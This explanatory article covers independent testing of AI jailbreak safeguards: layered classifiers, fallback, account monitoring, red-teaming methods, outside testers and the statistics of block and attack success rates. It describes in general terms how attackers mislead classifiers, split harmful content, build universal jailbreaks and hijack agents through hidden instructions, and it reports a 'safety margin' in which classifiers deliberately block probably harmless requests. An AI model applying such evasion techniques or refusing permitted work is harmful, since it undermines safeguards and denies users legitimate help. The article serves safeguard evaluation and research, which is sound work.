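# Independent testing of AI safeguards against jailbreaks, and what block rates mean

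## What are jailbreak safeguards, and who tests them from outside?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use safeguards to try to stop those models from helping people make weapons or break into computer networks. These safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, running separate programs that monitor conversations, and restricting who can have an account. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to give help its safeguards should have stopped. Developers look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses, and they let outsiders do the same.

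The results are often published as a block rate, the share of a stated set of attempts that a safeguard stopped. In a typical example, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, stated in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a new safeguard blocked one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Such a number is hard to interpret without knowing what the safeguard is and who was attacking it.

### One request, several layers

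When a user asks a chatbot for malware that would shut down a hospital's network, the first safeguard is the model's refusal training, in which the developer teaches it to decline such requests. This layer can be weak on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a Claude model protected only by its refusal training against 5,681 jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, and it blocked 14% of them. Newer models do much better. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts with its other safeguards off, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI had generated the prompts to beat its earlier models.

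The next layer is a classifier, a smaller automated system that reads requests, answers or the model's internal signals and blocks what it flags as harmful. On Anthropic's most capable public models, the Fable series, classifiers check every request. They also check whatever else the model reads, such as files and web search results, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains.

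If the malware request gets past this check and the model begins to answer, a classifier that checks the answer can still stop it. Sharma and colleagues' classifier scores the text at every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer as soon as a score is too high. Some answers look harmless until one sees the question, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. This increased the computation the safeguard needs by about half. To reduce it, they added a first classifier that needs less computation, screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the stronger classifier. In their final design, the first classifier is a probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the model already computes as it writes. The whole arrangement adds roughly 1% to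 the computation needed to run the model, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

OpenAI's version for Astra works similarly. In higher-risk uses, a classifier that monitors the model's internal signals pauses the answer while a second system checks whether the content is harmful. The answer then either resumes or stops permanently.

Instead of refusing a blocked request, the system may send it to a less capable model, which is called fallback. On Fable 5.2, requests for offensive hacking techniques go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and most blocked biology requests go to Claude Opus 5. The user sees a notice of the switch. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so the hospital request would probably fail there too. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no fallback, and developers using Anthropic's API have to turn fallback on themselves.

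The last layer is monitoring accounts over time. OpenAI sends accounts that reach certain risk levels to automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It can then tighten the blocking on an account, withdraw access to advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the user. Anthropic announced at the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026 that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Monitoring accounts makes jailbreaks that take many tries less useful, because an attacker who needs a thousand tries may lose the account after fifty.

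The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and their safeguards, describes three kinds of safeguards in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. "System safeguards" include refusal training and classifiers, "access safeguards" keep dangerous people from getting access at all, and "maintenance safeguards" keep the other two working as new jailbreaks appear.

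Layered safeguards help only to the extent that they fail on different inputs. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of stacking layers by replaying a sample of prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Refusal training alone left an attack success rate of about 14%, barely below the 16% for a model with no safety training. The rate was low even for that model, probably because attackers had often changed the meaning of the question to get it past the safeguards. A classifier on the request brought the rate down to 2%, and a second one on the answer brought it to 0.5%.

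### The threshold

The prototype that produced that 0.5% refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That refusal rate is too high for a product anyone could sell, and it results from how classifiers decide what to block.

A classifier gives each message a score, s, and the developer picks a threshold, t. The system blocks a message when s is greater than t. With any given classifier, lowering t stops more harmful messages but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that the classifier blocks.

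For their next version, Sharma and colleagues therefore began by limiting false positives. They allowed refusals to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on a public collection of real multi-turn chats, with looser limits on two other sets of queries. They then searched for the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreak attempts within those limits. The resulting system blocked 95% of the chemical-weapons attempts and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Better classifiers can catch more jailbreak attempts while refusing fewer harmless requests. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues refused 0.05% of production traffic.

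Anthropic describes its setting for Fable 5 as a "safety margin". The company tuned the classifiers to block any request that doesn't look clearly safe, including many that it knew were probably harmless. Some jailbreaks therefore get through only on requests within this margin, and the help they obtain was never dangerous. The margin blocks some of users' legitimate work, but it also means the classifiers can miss some borderline requests without allowing dangerous help.

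A block rate applies only at the threshold where it was measured. In the best-known finding of Sharma and colleagues, red-teamers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype with the 44% refusal rate and found no universal jailbreak. The researchers tested their improved classifiers only with automated attacks.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak works for only one or a few requests. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works for most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons. Anthropic also defines a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which gets no further than the safety margin.

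Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious harm usually takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker needs help with each of N steps. They give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, a figure they took from their most successful red-teamer. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6 to the power N, or about 0.6% for ten steps. Their version also gives the attacker partial answers the rest of the time, and they present it as an illustration, not an estimate. A universal jailbreak pushes the chance at each step close to 1, so having many steps no longer protects against the attacker. Universal jailbreaks matter most for novices, who cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one and so need the technique to work reliably.

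There is no agreed cut-off for calling a jailbreak "universal". *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the same added text must work across many requests, possibly in unrelated domains. OpenAI says a universal jailbreak must succeed on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. Sharma and colleagues say it works on the "vast majority" of queries in one domain, while Cunningham and colleagues, citing them, say a majority.

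Whether a test finds a "universal jailbreak" can depend on the threshold. In the red-teaming exercise of Sharma and colleagues, participants had to get answers to ten questions with half the detail an unprotected model would give. None of the 113 reports managed all ten, which is the basis for the claim of "no universal jailbreak". But nine reports answered more than six, a majority of the questions. Sharma and colleagues reply that many high-scoring answers exploited the automated grader, the model that decided whether an answer counted as harmful help, and were less useful than their scores suggest. Under a stricter standard of detail, no report answered more than five. Both points seem fair, so a claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak should state its threshold.

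### Testing the model and testing its safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do with its safeguards off, while a safeguard test measures what an attacker can get from it with them on. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 illustrate the distinction because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is for the public and has the full set, whereas Mythos has some of them lifted and goes to a small group of vetted organisations.

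OpenAI commissioned both kinds of test for Astra. Irregular, a security company, found that the model could solve 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. This result measures capability, which affects how much damage a successful jailbreak could do. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a version with safeguards in place, which refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. The two results measure different things, so neither can replace the other. Published results also mix settings, which is easy to miss. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the capability results reflect a special access programme for security work, while the 91.5% refusal figure describes the model without its classifiers.

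Independent benchmarkers ran into the same problem with Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that the testing company Vals AI gave the model a set of graduate-level science questions and published two scores. Accuracy was 93.18% with fallback answers from Opus 4.8 included, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure. The second score is a poor measure of how much science the model knows, and it doesn't measure how well the classifiers resist attack, because nobody was trying to get round them.

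Estimating risk requires testing both the safeguards and the model's capabilities. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* sets out a method in which red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and capability tests separately measure what the attacker would gain.

### The outside testers

Outsiders who test safeguards fall into four groups:

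- Government institutes. UK AISI red-teams the safeguards of leading developers. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce, which tests models and safeguards with an eye to national security.
- Non-profits. FAR.AI is a research organisation that studies AI safety and red-teams commercial models.
- Commercial red-teaming firms. Gray Swan builds automated attack tools and uses them to test how well AI systems hold up.
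- Researchers in bug bounties, which are programmes that pay anyone accepted into them for each weakness they report.

In the talk *Safeguards in 2025+*, Davies (2025), the head of UK AISI's safeguards team, said the team's work in 2024 was to try to extract harmful information through jailbreaks and see how difficult that was. Some of this work continues between product launches. OpenAI reports that UK AISI has red-teamed its biological safeguards in an ongoing collaboration, and does not tie the work to any single release. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that after two years of testing, the institute had found some form of bypass for every system it examined. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards of Fable 5 while the model was offline in June 2026 after a US export-control order.

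Bug bounties bring in many outside testers. For the exercise with the ten questions, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 of those invited took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 per report and paid out $95,000 in total.

The developer's own figure needs an outside check, most obviously because the developer sells the product and also chooses the jailbreak attempts, the grader and the threshold. The UK government gave two more reasons for setting up its institute: companies' own safety research follows no common standard of quality or consistency, and some tests need sensitive national-security knowledge that only governments hold.

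There is also direct evidence that the result depends on who attacks. Anthropic's bug bounty for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, but UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial session. Similarly, in Cunningham and colleagues' bounty for an earlier design, participants found no jailbreak that answered all the target questions in full detail, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

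Developers do have the advantage of seeing more than outside testers. OpenAI's internal red-teamers could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, while the four private firms it hired saw only which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. A developer's own test can therefore be more thorough. UK AISI's principles allow for this by letting third parties either attack the system themselves or assess the evidence the developer has gathered.

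## How does an outside team test a safeguard?

Outside tests of safeguards vary a lot in size, but most follow the same steps. The tester and the developer first agree on what the safeguard must prevent and what the tester can see. The tester then writes a set of harmful goals, tries to get the model to help with them, grades the answers and reports the results. Ideally, the tester attacks again after the developer has fixed the weaknesses.

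### What the safeguard must prevent

UK AISI set out a procedure for this in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which it published in February 2025 with a template of questions for developers. The AI Security Institute's own summary lists five things for a developer to document:

1. The requirements, meaning what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers the developer has in mind and what it assumes about them. A usage policy that forbids cyberattacks, for instance, becomes a requirement that the safeguards stop users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model.
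2. The safeguards it plans to use. The developer can withhold commercially sensitive details from some of the people involved.
3. Evidence that the safeguards work, such as results from red-teaming or from existing sets of prompts. Outside testers mostly contribute here.
4. A plan for testing again at regular intervals, because new jailbreaks appear after launch.
5. A justification, drawing on all of the above, for believing that the safeguards meet the requirements and will keep meeting them. UK AISI suggests showing this to outsiders for criticism and publishing a redacted version.

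The principles let the developer define the attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the whole procedure for a hypothetical developer. The attacker in this example has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. This definition determines much of the later test, including how skilled the red-teamers need to be and which requests they should try. A safeguard that passes could still fail against a well-funded state team, because the red-teamers didn't try to imitate one.

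### What the tester can see

Access is partly a matter of how far into the system the tester can look. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels:

- With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads answers. The developer may also let the tester read the model's reasoning, switch off classifiers or use a version of the model without refusal training.
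- With grey-box access, the tester also sees some of the internals, such as the classifiers' responses or the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word. The tester may also be able to train the model further on new data.
- With white-box access, the tester can examine all of the model's internal computations and test the classifiers separately from the model.

Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access gives more reliable results, because someone who can only send prompts will test only a tiny part of what users could type. But deeper access also creates security risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list seven, including theft of the model and accidental exposure of sensitive material, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported report from the British defence think tank RUSI. They also found no agreed standard for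 how much access is enough.

The most detailed public accounts of deep access come from September 2025, when both large American developers described their work with CAISI and UK AISI. Anthropic's account is Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), and OpenAI's is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). Between them, the companies gave the government testers the following:

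| Access | Given by | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype safeguards | Both | Finding weaknesses before launch |
| Models with safeguards removed | Both | Developing an attack on an unprotected model, then refining it against more and more layers; measuring how much help an unprotected model gives |
| Internal policies on what to block | Both | Aiming at requests the safeguard should stop, without having to guess |
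| Live classifier scores | Anthropic | Seeing whether a change to an attack brought it closer to success |
| Reasoning of the monitoring models | OpenAI | Seeing why the monitor flagged an attempt |
| The option to switch off single safeguards and account bans | OpenAI | Testing one layer at a time without losing accounts |

Live classifier scores are especially useful to an attacker because they show whether a change to a prompt helped, even if the prompt is still blocked. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a change lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7. An ordinary user would see only that both versions were blocked, but a tester who can see the scores would know to build on the change.

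Anthropic's collaboration had lasted about a year when Anthropic published its post, with daily contact during critical phases. UK AISI began working on OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week.

### Writing the harmful goals

A tester needs requests that the safeguard clearly ought to stop. Choosing them is harder than it sounds, since many requests are harmful only because of their stated purpose. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of models by FAR.AI (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of someone asking how to get a gun to shoot a crowd. Without the stated purpose, this is a question about how to get a gun, and a model that answers it hasn't necessarily failed.

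For their main set, Timm and colleagues therefore wanted goals whose technical content is harmful in itself. They had a jailbroken open model write candidates, and three other models rated them. Two outside specialists then checked whether each remaining goal was scientifically sensible, whether it went beyond ordinary legitimate uses, and whether an attacker could make it sound innocent. This produced 180 goals across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Specialists did not review the second set, which contains 180 less technical requests with obvious harmful intent.

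The specialists partly disagreed about the chemistry and explosives goals, where dangerous knowledge overlaps with industrial and safety work. As a check, Timm and colleagues gave the models the goals without any jailbreak, and the models refused almost all of the chemistry and explosives ones. So the developers had mostly trained their models to treat these requests as harmful.

Red-teaming exercises with people tend to use far fewer questions. Cunningham and colleagues used eight, which is enough to see whether one technique works across several kinds of request and lets red-teamers spend a long time on each question. But eight questions cover little of a field like biology, so the choice of questions matters more.

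### Attacking

An attack can be static, meaning it is fixed in advance, or adaptive, meaning it changes in response to the target's answers. Human red-teamers nearly always adapt their attacks, and some automated tools do too.

Clymer and colleagues give detailed advice on choosing and paying the attackers. Their hypothetical developer hires contractors with proven skill at evading safeguards and adds members of the public through a bug bounty. The contractors get a flat wage and a bonus for doing more damage to the safeguards. They hold no shares in the developer, because shareholders would profit from a product that a successful attack could delay. They can rephrase a request, split it up or take the easiest requests first, and they can use anything a real attacker could, including jailbreaks sold on black markets.

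Account bans need separate treatment because red-teamers who kept getting banned would spend their time opening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. In Clymer and colleagues' design, the system notifies red-teamers when it would have banned them, without banning them, and adds a penalty to the time they have used. A second red team sets the size of the penalty by working out how long a banned user would need to get a new account.

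The result is a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many harmful requests they got the model to fulfill over time. Unlike a single block rate, the curve shows whether success took an hour or a month, and whether one discovery made all the other requests succeed too.

### Grading

A model can comply with a request and still give a useless answer, so the tester has to decide how much help counts as a successful jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues kept the earlier standard of half the detail an unprotected model would give, and scored each answer against a marking scheme.

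Timm and colleagues used an automated grader that counted an answer as a jailbreak only if it passed three checks. The answer had to score at least 0.75 out of 1 each for compliance with the request and relevance to the goal, and it had to contain at least half of the harmful details in a marking scheme. Human red-teamers on their team also labelled 600 attempts, and the grader's labels matched theirs on 89%. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the actual jailbreaks.

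Those misses matter because Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal only if it works on more than 75% of the goals in at least one domain. If the grader's errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak that really worked on 90% of the goals would score about 69% and not count as universal. The errors probably aren't spread that evenly, but the published counts of universal jailbreaks are more likely to be too low than too high.

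### Reporting, fixing and retesting

A tester usually gives the developer more detail than it publishes, because a full public report would also show attackers how to get past the safeguard. In the 2025 work, the testers reported weaknesses privately, and the companies later described them in general terms.

Some attacks misled Anthropic's classifiers about the context of a request, and others disguised harmful content or broke it into harmless-looking pieces. The government testers also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but it restructured the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak because it thought a patch would not stop similar attacks.

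UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, but others concerned the product around them. In certain configurations, harmful content could get in or out without triggering moderation. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this, however high its block rate, because the content never reached the classifier.

CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. It found two flaws and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. It later found a way to combine them with an attack on the AI model. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Neither company says how long its other fixes took.

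OpenAI and UK AISI went through several rounds of attacking and fixing the safeguards. By the end, according to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have been banned first. This seems plausible, but bans were turned off during the test, so it is a prediction about the whole system that the testers did not observe. Neither company's post gives success rates before and after the fixes. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the in-depth access but adds no results.

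Retesting has to continue after launch. In Clymer and colleagues' scenario, the developer keeps a red team searching for new jailbreaks and restricts access to the model if the estimated risk gets close to a limit set in advance.

### How access and time affect the result

A tester with more access than a criminal tends to underestimate how well a safeguard would hold up against that criminal. UK AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors and didn't have to worry about bans, so an equally skilled criminal would probably need longer to find a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues deliberately build in this bias, since a developer that plans for a stronger attacker should also be safe from a weaker one.

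Too little time, by contrast, makes a safeguard look better than it is. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can run existing tools, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, yet outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. After launch, many attackers can work on a model for months and share what they find, so they may find jailbreaks that a week of testing missed.

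The strength of the evidence from a test depends on the testers' expertise, access and time. It is good evidence that a safeguard is strong if experts with inside access fail to break it for months, and good evidence that it is weak if someone with an ordinary account breaks it in a day. A success by the experts or a failure by the ordinary user is less informative. A test with deep access and a one-week deadline could make the safeguard look either weaker or stronger than it is.

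Allowing more time for testing means either delaying the launch or starting earlier. Developers often keep changing a model in the last weeks before launch, so a test that starts early may examine a version that differs from the deployed configuration, which is the exact combination of model, safeguards and access rules that users get.

### Four designs

Expert red-teaming, as in the 2025 collaborations, is the best way to find out whether a serious jailbreak exists. Experts can keep working on a weakness that at first looks useless to attackers, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent. But their results are hard to compare. If one team breaks a model in ten hours and another breaks a different model in forty, the difference may be due to the teams rather than the models.

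A fixed benchmark avoids this problem by running the same attacks on every model. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. All the attacks were static, and the testers had only the access that any paying developer has. They found no universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On Grok 4.5, a model from SpaceXAI, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations and 385 of the expert's 500 were universal.

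The benchmark is good evidence that Grok 4.5 was much easier to jailbreak than the other two models. It is weaker evidence that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are secure, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge. They left out adaptive attacks because of the cost, although these can be particularly effective against well-defended models. Developers can also patch attacks that circulate widely, so a benchmark gets easier to pass over time.

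A public competition brings in many people who adapt their attacks when they fail. CAISI, UK AISI, Gray Swan and several developers ran one on AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. It tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads to turn the agent against its user. Hijacking differs from a jailbreak for misuse, where the user is the attacker, so the results don't measure how well classifiers stop requests about weapons.

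Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and didn't reveal it in its final message to the user. The attack success rate, here the share of all attempts that succeeded, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Although Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, attackers still beat it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

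The competition can rank models fairly well because the organisers hid the models' names and most models attracted a similar number of attackers. The absolute rates are harder to interpret because participants chose where to put their effort, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. Participants also saw more of the agent's conversation than a real attacker normally would, which makes the rates conservative, but they couldn't continue an attack over several turns.

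When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a selection of the successful attacks, the 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark made from attacks on weak models will therefore overstate how well strong models resist attack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* similarly argues that competitions are useful because they show what determined attackers can do to models that already resist known static attacks.

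Competitions can also supply new benchmarks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier one, in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in March and April 2025, for $171,800 in prizes. Automated graders judged the attempts, and experts from the government institutes handled appeals that needed closer review. The organisers then made a benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks, and most agents failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries. Gray Swan has also kept running the hijacking contest, with rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection.

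A bug bounty is like a competition, but it usually covers one developer's system and doesn't rank models. It attracts people with very different skills, who have good reason to try hard because it pays only for success. Anthropic values bounties for the number and variety of reports, and relies on expert teams for complex attacks that need deep technical knowledge.

When a bounty finds nothing, it is difficult to know how hard participants tried. They may have given up early or never made a serious attempt. Cunningham and colleagues had to rely on participants' own reports of how long they had spent on their jailbreaks. When counting red-teaming queries, they excluded users if the classifiers had refused 5% or fewer of their queries, since some of these users might have joined to use the model for something else.

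## What does a block rate count, and how certain is it?

A block rate is the number of attempts a safeguard stopped divided by the number of attempts in the test. An attack success rate has a different numerator, which is either the number of attempts that got harmful help, according to the grader, or the number of goals for which at least one attempt did.

Suppose testers choose 50 harmful goals and make 20 attempts at each, or 1,000 in all. The classifier blocks 900 of them. Of the 100 that get past it, the model refuses 60 and gives useless answers to another 25, so 15 attempts get harmful help. The classifier's block rate is 90%, and the attack success rate is 1.5% when counted by attempt. If the 15 successes are spread over 12 goals, it is 24% when counted by goal.

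All three figures are correct. The success rate is below 10% when counted by attempt and above 10% when counted by goal, so it can't be found by subtracting the block rate from 100%. An attempt can also count as both blocked and successful if a classifier that checks the answer as the model writes it cuts the answer off after the useful part.

A block rate depends as much on which attempts the testers choose as on how the safeguard handles them. If a safeguard stops 900 of 1,000 serious attempts, its block rate is 90%. If the testers add 9,000 old jailbreaks that it always stops, the block rate rises to 99%, although the safeguard hasn't changed.

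### Stacked layers

Developers use several layers of safeguards. Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the combined failure rate only if the failures are independent, meaning that an attempt that has got past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. If two such layers each miss 10% of attempts, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, and stop 99%.

Two safeguard layers that each block 90% of attempts would together block 99% only if their failures were independent. That is unlikely, because some attempts are hard for any safeguard to recognise. Suppose 80% of attempts are crude and both layers always stop them, while each layer stops only half of the other 20%. Each layer still has a block rate of 90%. But a quarter of the harder attempts get past both layers, even if the layers' failures on those attempts are independent. The combined block rate is therefore 95%,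 and the 5% of attempts missed is five times the 1% you would get by multiplying the two miss rates. In the worst case, both layers miss exactly the same attempts and the second adds nothing.

Real attackers also look for attempts that are hard to block. Testers therefore have to measure the combined block rate with all the layers on, as Sharma and colleagues did when they replayed the same prompts while adding one layer at a time.

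### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. In their medical analogy, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for two years and 40% of patients on the old one survive for three. These results don't show that the new treatment is better, and a larger trial wouldn't help, because the two percentages measure different things.

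An attack success rate is an estimate of some underlying probability, and in their framework four choices determine which one:

- The success criterion, which defines the answers that count as harmful help.
- The distribution of goals, meaning the range of harmful requests that the test should represent.
- The attack conditions, including what the attackers know, what they can access and what resources they have.
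- The aggregation, meaning how the results of single attempts combine into a result for a goal. A goal might count as broken if any of 50 attempts succeeds, or only if a single attempt does.

Two block rates are comparable if they estimate comparable probabilities and both estimates are accurate. An estimate can be inaccurate even when everyone agrees on the four choices, because the test questions may not represent the intended goals, and the grader may not apply the intended criterion.

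Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods using 160 "harmful" questions, some of them poorly chosen. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten questions about political activities, only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. A model that answers such questions gets a high attack success rate without doing anything its developer forbids.

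Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of mismatched aggregation is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for a new method and 0.31 for an older one. The new method collected 392 answers for each goal, eight under each of 49 settings of the model. A scoring model then picked the most promising answer, and the goal counted as broken if the grader accepted that answer. The older method worked mainly on composing a prompt, then collected a single answer. With 392 tries, a method that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 98% of cases. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two numbers. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the older method 392 tries too, using prompts it produced along the way.

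They also tested repetition alone by sending each of Chu and colleagues' 160 questions, without any jailbreak, 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, with a setting that made its answers unusually random. For 83% of the questions, the grader counted at least one answer as a success. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for the same model with one try per question, and 88% for the best of their jailbreak methods with about 50 tries. Most of the other methods scored below 60%.

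The two teams used different graders, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable, and some of the questions were harmless. Still, much of the apparent success of some of those methods may have come from the number of tries. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these figures don't show how well current products resist attack. But more tries can raise the measured success rate for any model whose answers vary from one try to the next.

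Combining the results of several tries can also make an attack look weaker. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal as broken only if every try succeeds. Suppose an attack works half the time and the testers make ten independent tries at each goal. It breaks 99.9% of goals under the "any try" rule but only 0.1% under the "every try" rule. The "any try" rule suits an attacker who can recognise a good answer and needs only one, while the "every try" rule is closer to the situation of a novice, who needs the attack to work reliably.

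### Repeated tries

If each try at a goal has the same chance p of success, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance that K tries all fail is (1 − p)^K. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

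| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Cutting an attacker's chance of success per try to a tenth means they need about ten times as many tries. This is a real gain if tries are expensive or lead to a ban, but a small one if the attacker can automate them.

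But real tries are not independent, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. One reason is that some goals are harder to achieve than others. Suppose an attacker always succeeds at one goal in a hundred and never at the rest, so the average chance per try is 1%. After 100 tries at each goal, the attacker has still achieved only 1% of them, whereas the formula gives 63%.

Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect of the spread between goals when they made a model's answers more random. The success rate for single tries stayed at about 20%, except at the most extreme settings, but the share of goals achieved at least once in 49 tries rose. The added randomness lowered the chance of success for many goals but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and a small chance is often enough for one success in 49 tries.

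Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that the natural remedy, which is to estimate the chance for each goal separately, apply the formula to each and average the results, gives answers that are too low. They made 100 tries at each of 159 harmful requests and used the results to predict the success rate with 1,000 tries. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, the prediction was 77% and the measured rate was 93%.

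The error comes from goals with a small chance of success. If a goal has a 0.5% chance per try, there is a 61% probability that 100 tries will all fail. If they do, the tester estimates the chance per try as zero, and the formula then predicts zero successes for any number of tries. But the probability that at least one of 1,000 tries would succeed is over 99%.

Feng and colleagues instead assume that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of goals that survive then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of tries and α depends on how many goals have a chance close to zero. This lets a tester extrapolate from n tries to a larger number N:

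success rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − success rate at n) × (n/N)^α

For example, suppose an attacker achieves 80% of goals within 100 tries and α is 0.4. With 1,000 tries, the share of goals not achieved is multiplied by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.4, so it falls from 20% to 8% and the success rate rises to 92%. Across twelve combinations of attack, model and grader, this method reduced the average error from 12.0 percentage points to 1.7.

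Which of two attacks works better can also depend on the number of tries. In the same experiments, one attack did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, it had succeeded on 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for the other attack. Testing at a single number of tries can't show this change, so *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) recommends plotting successes against the number of tries. It also recommends trying the plain request as many times as the attack, to separate the effect of the jailbreak from the effect of asking again.

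These methods account for differences between goals, but they treat tries at the same goal as independent. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so later tries should have a better chance, and a technique that works on one goal may work on many others. Repetition can also be less useful than the formula predicts. A classifier whose only input is the request will normally give the same text the same score, so resending a blocked request usually won't help, and an account ban ends the series of tries.

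### Errors by the grader

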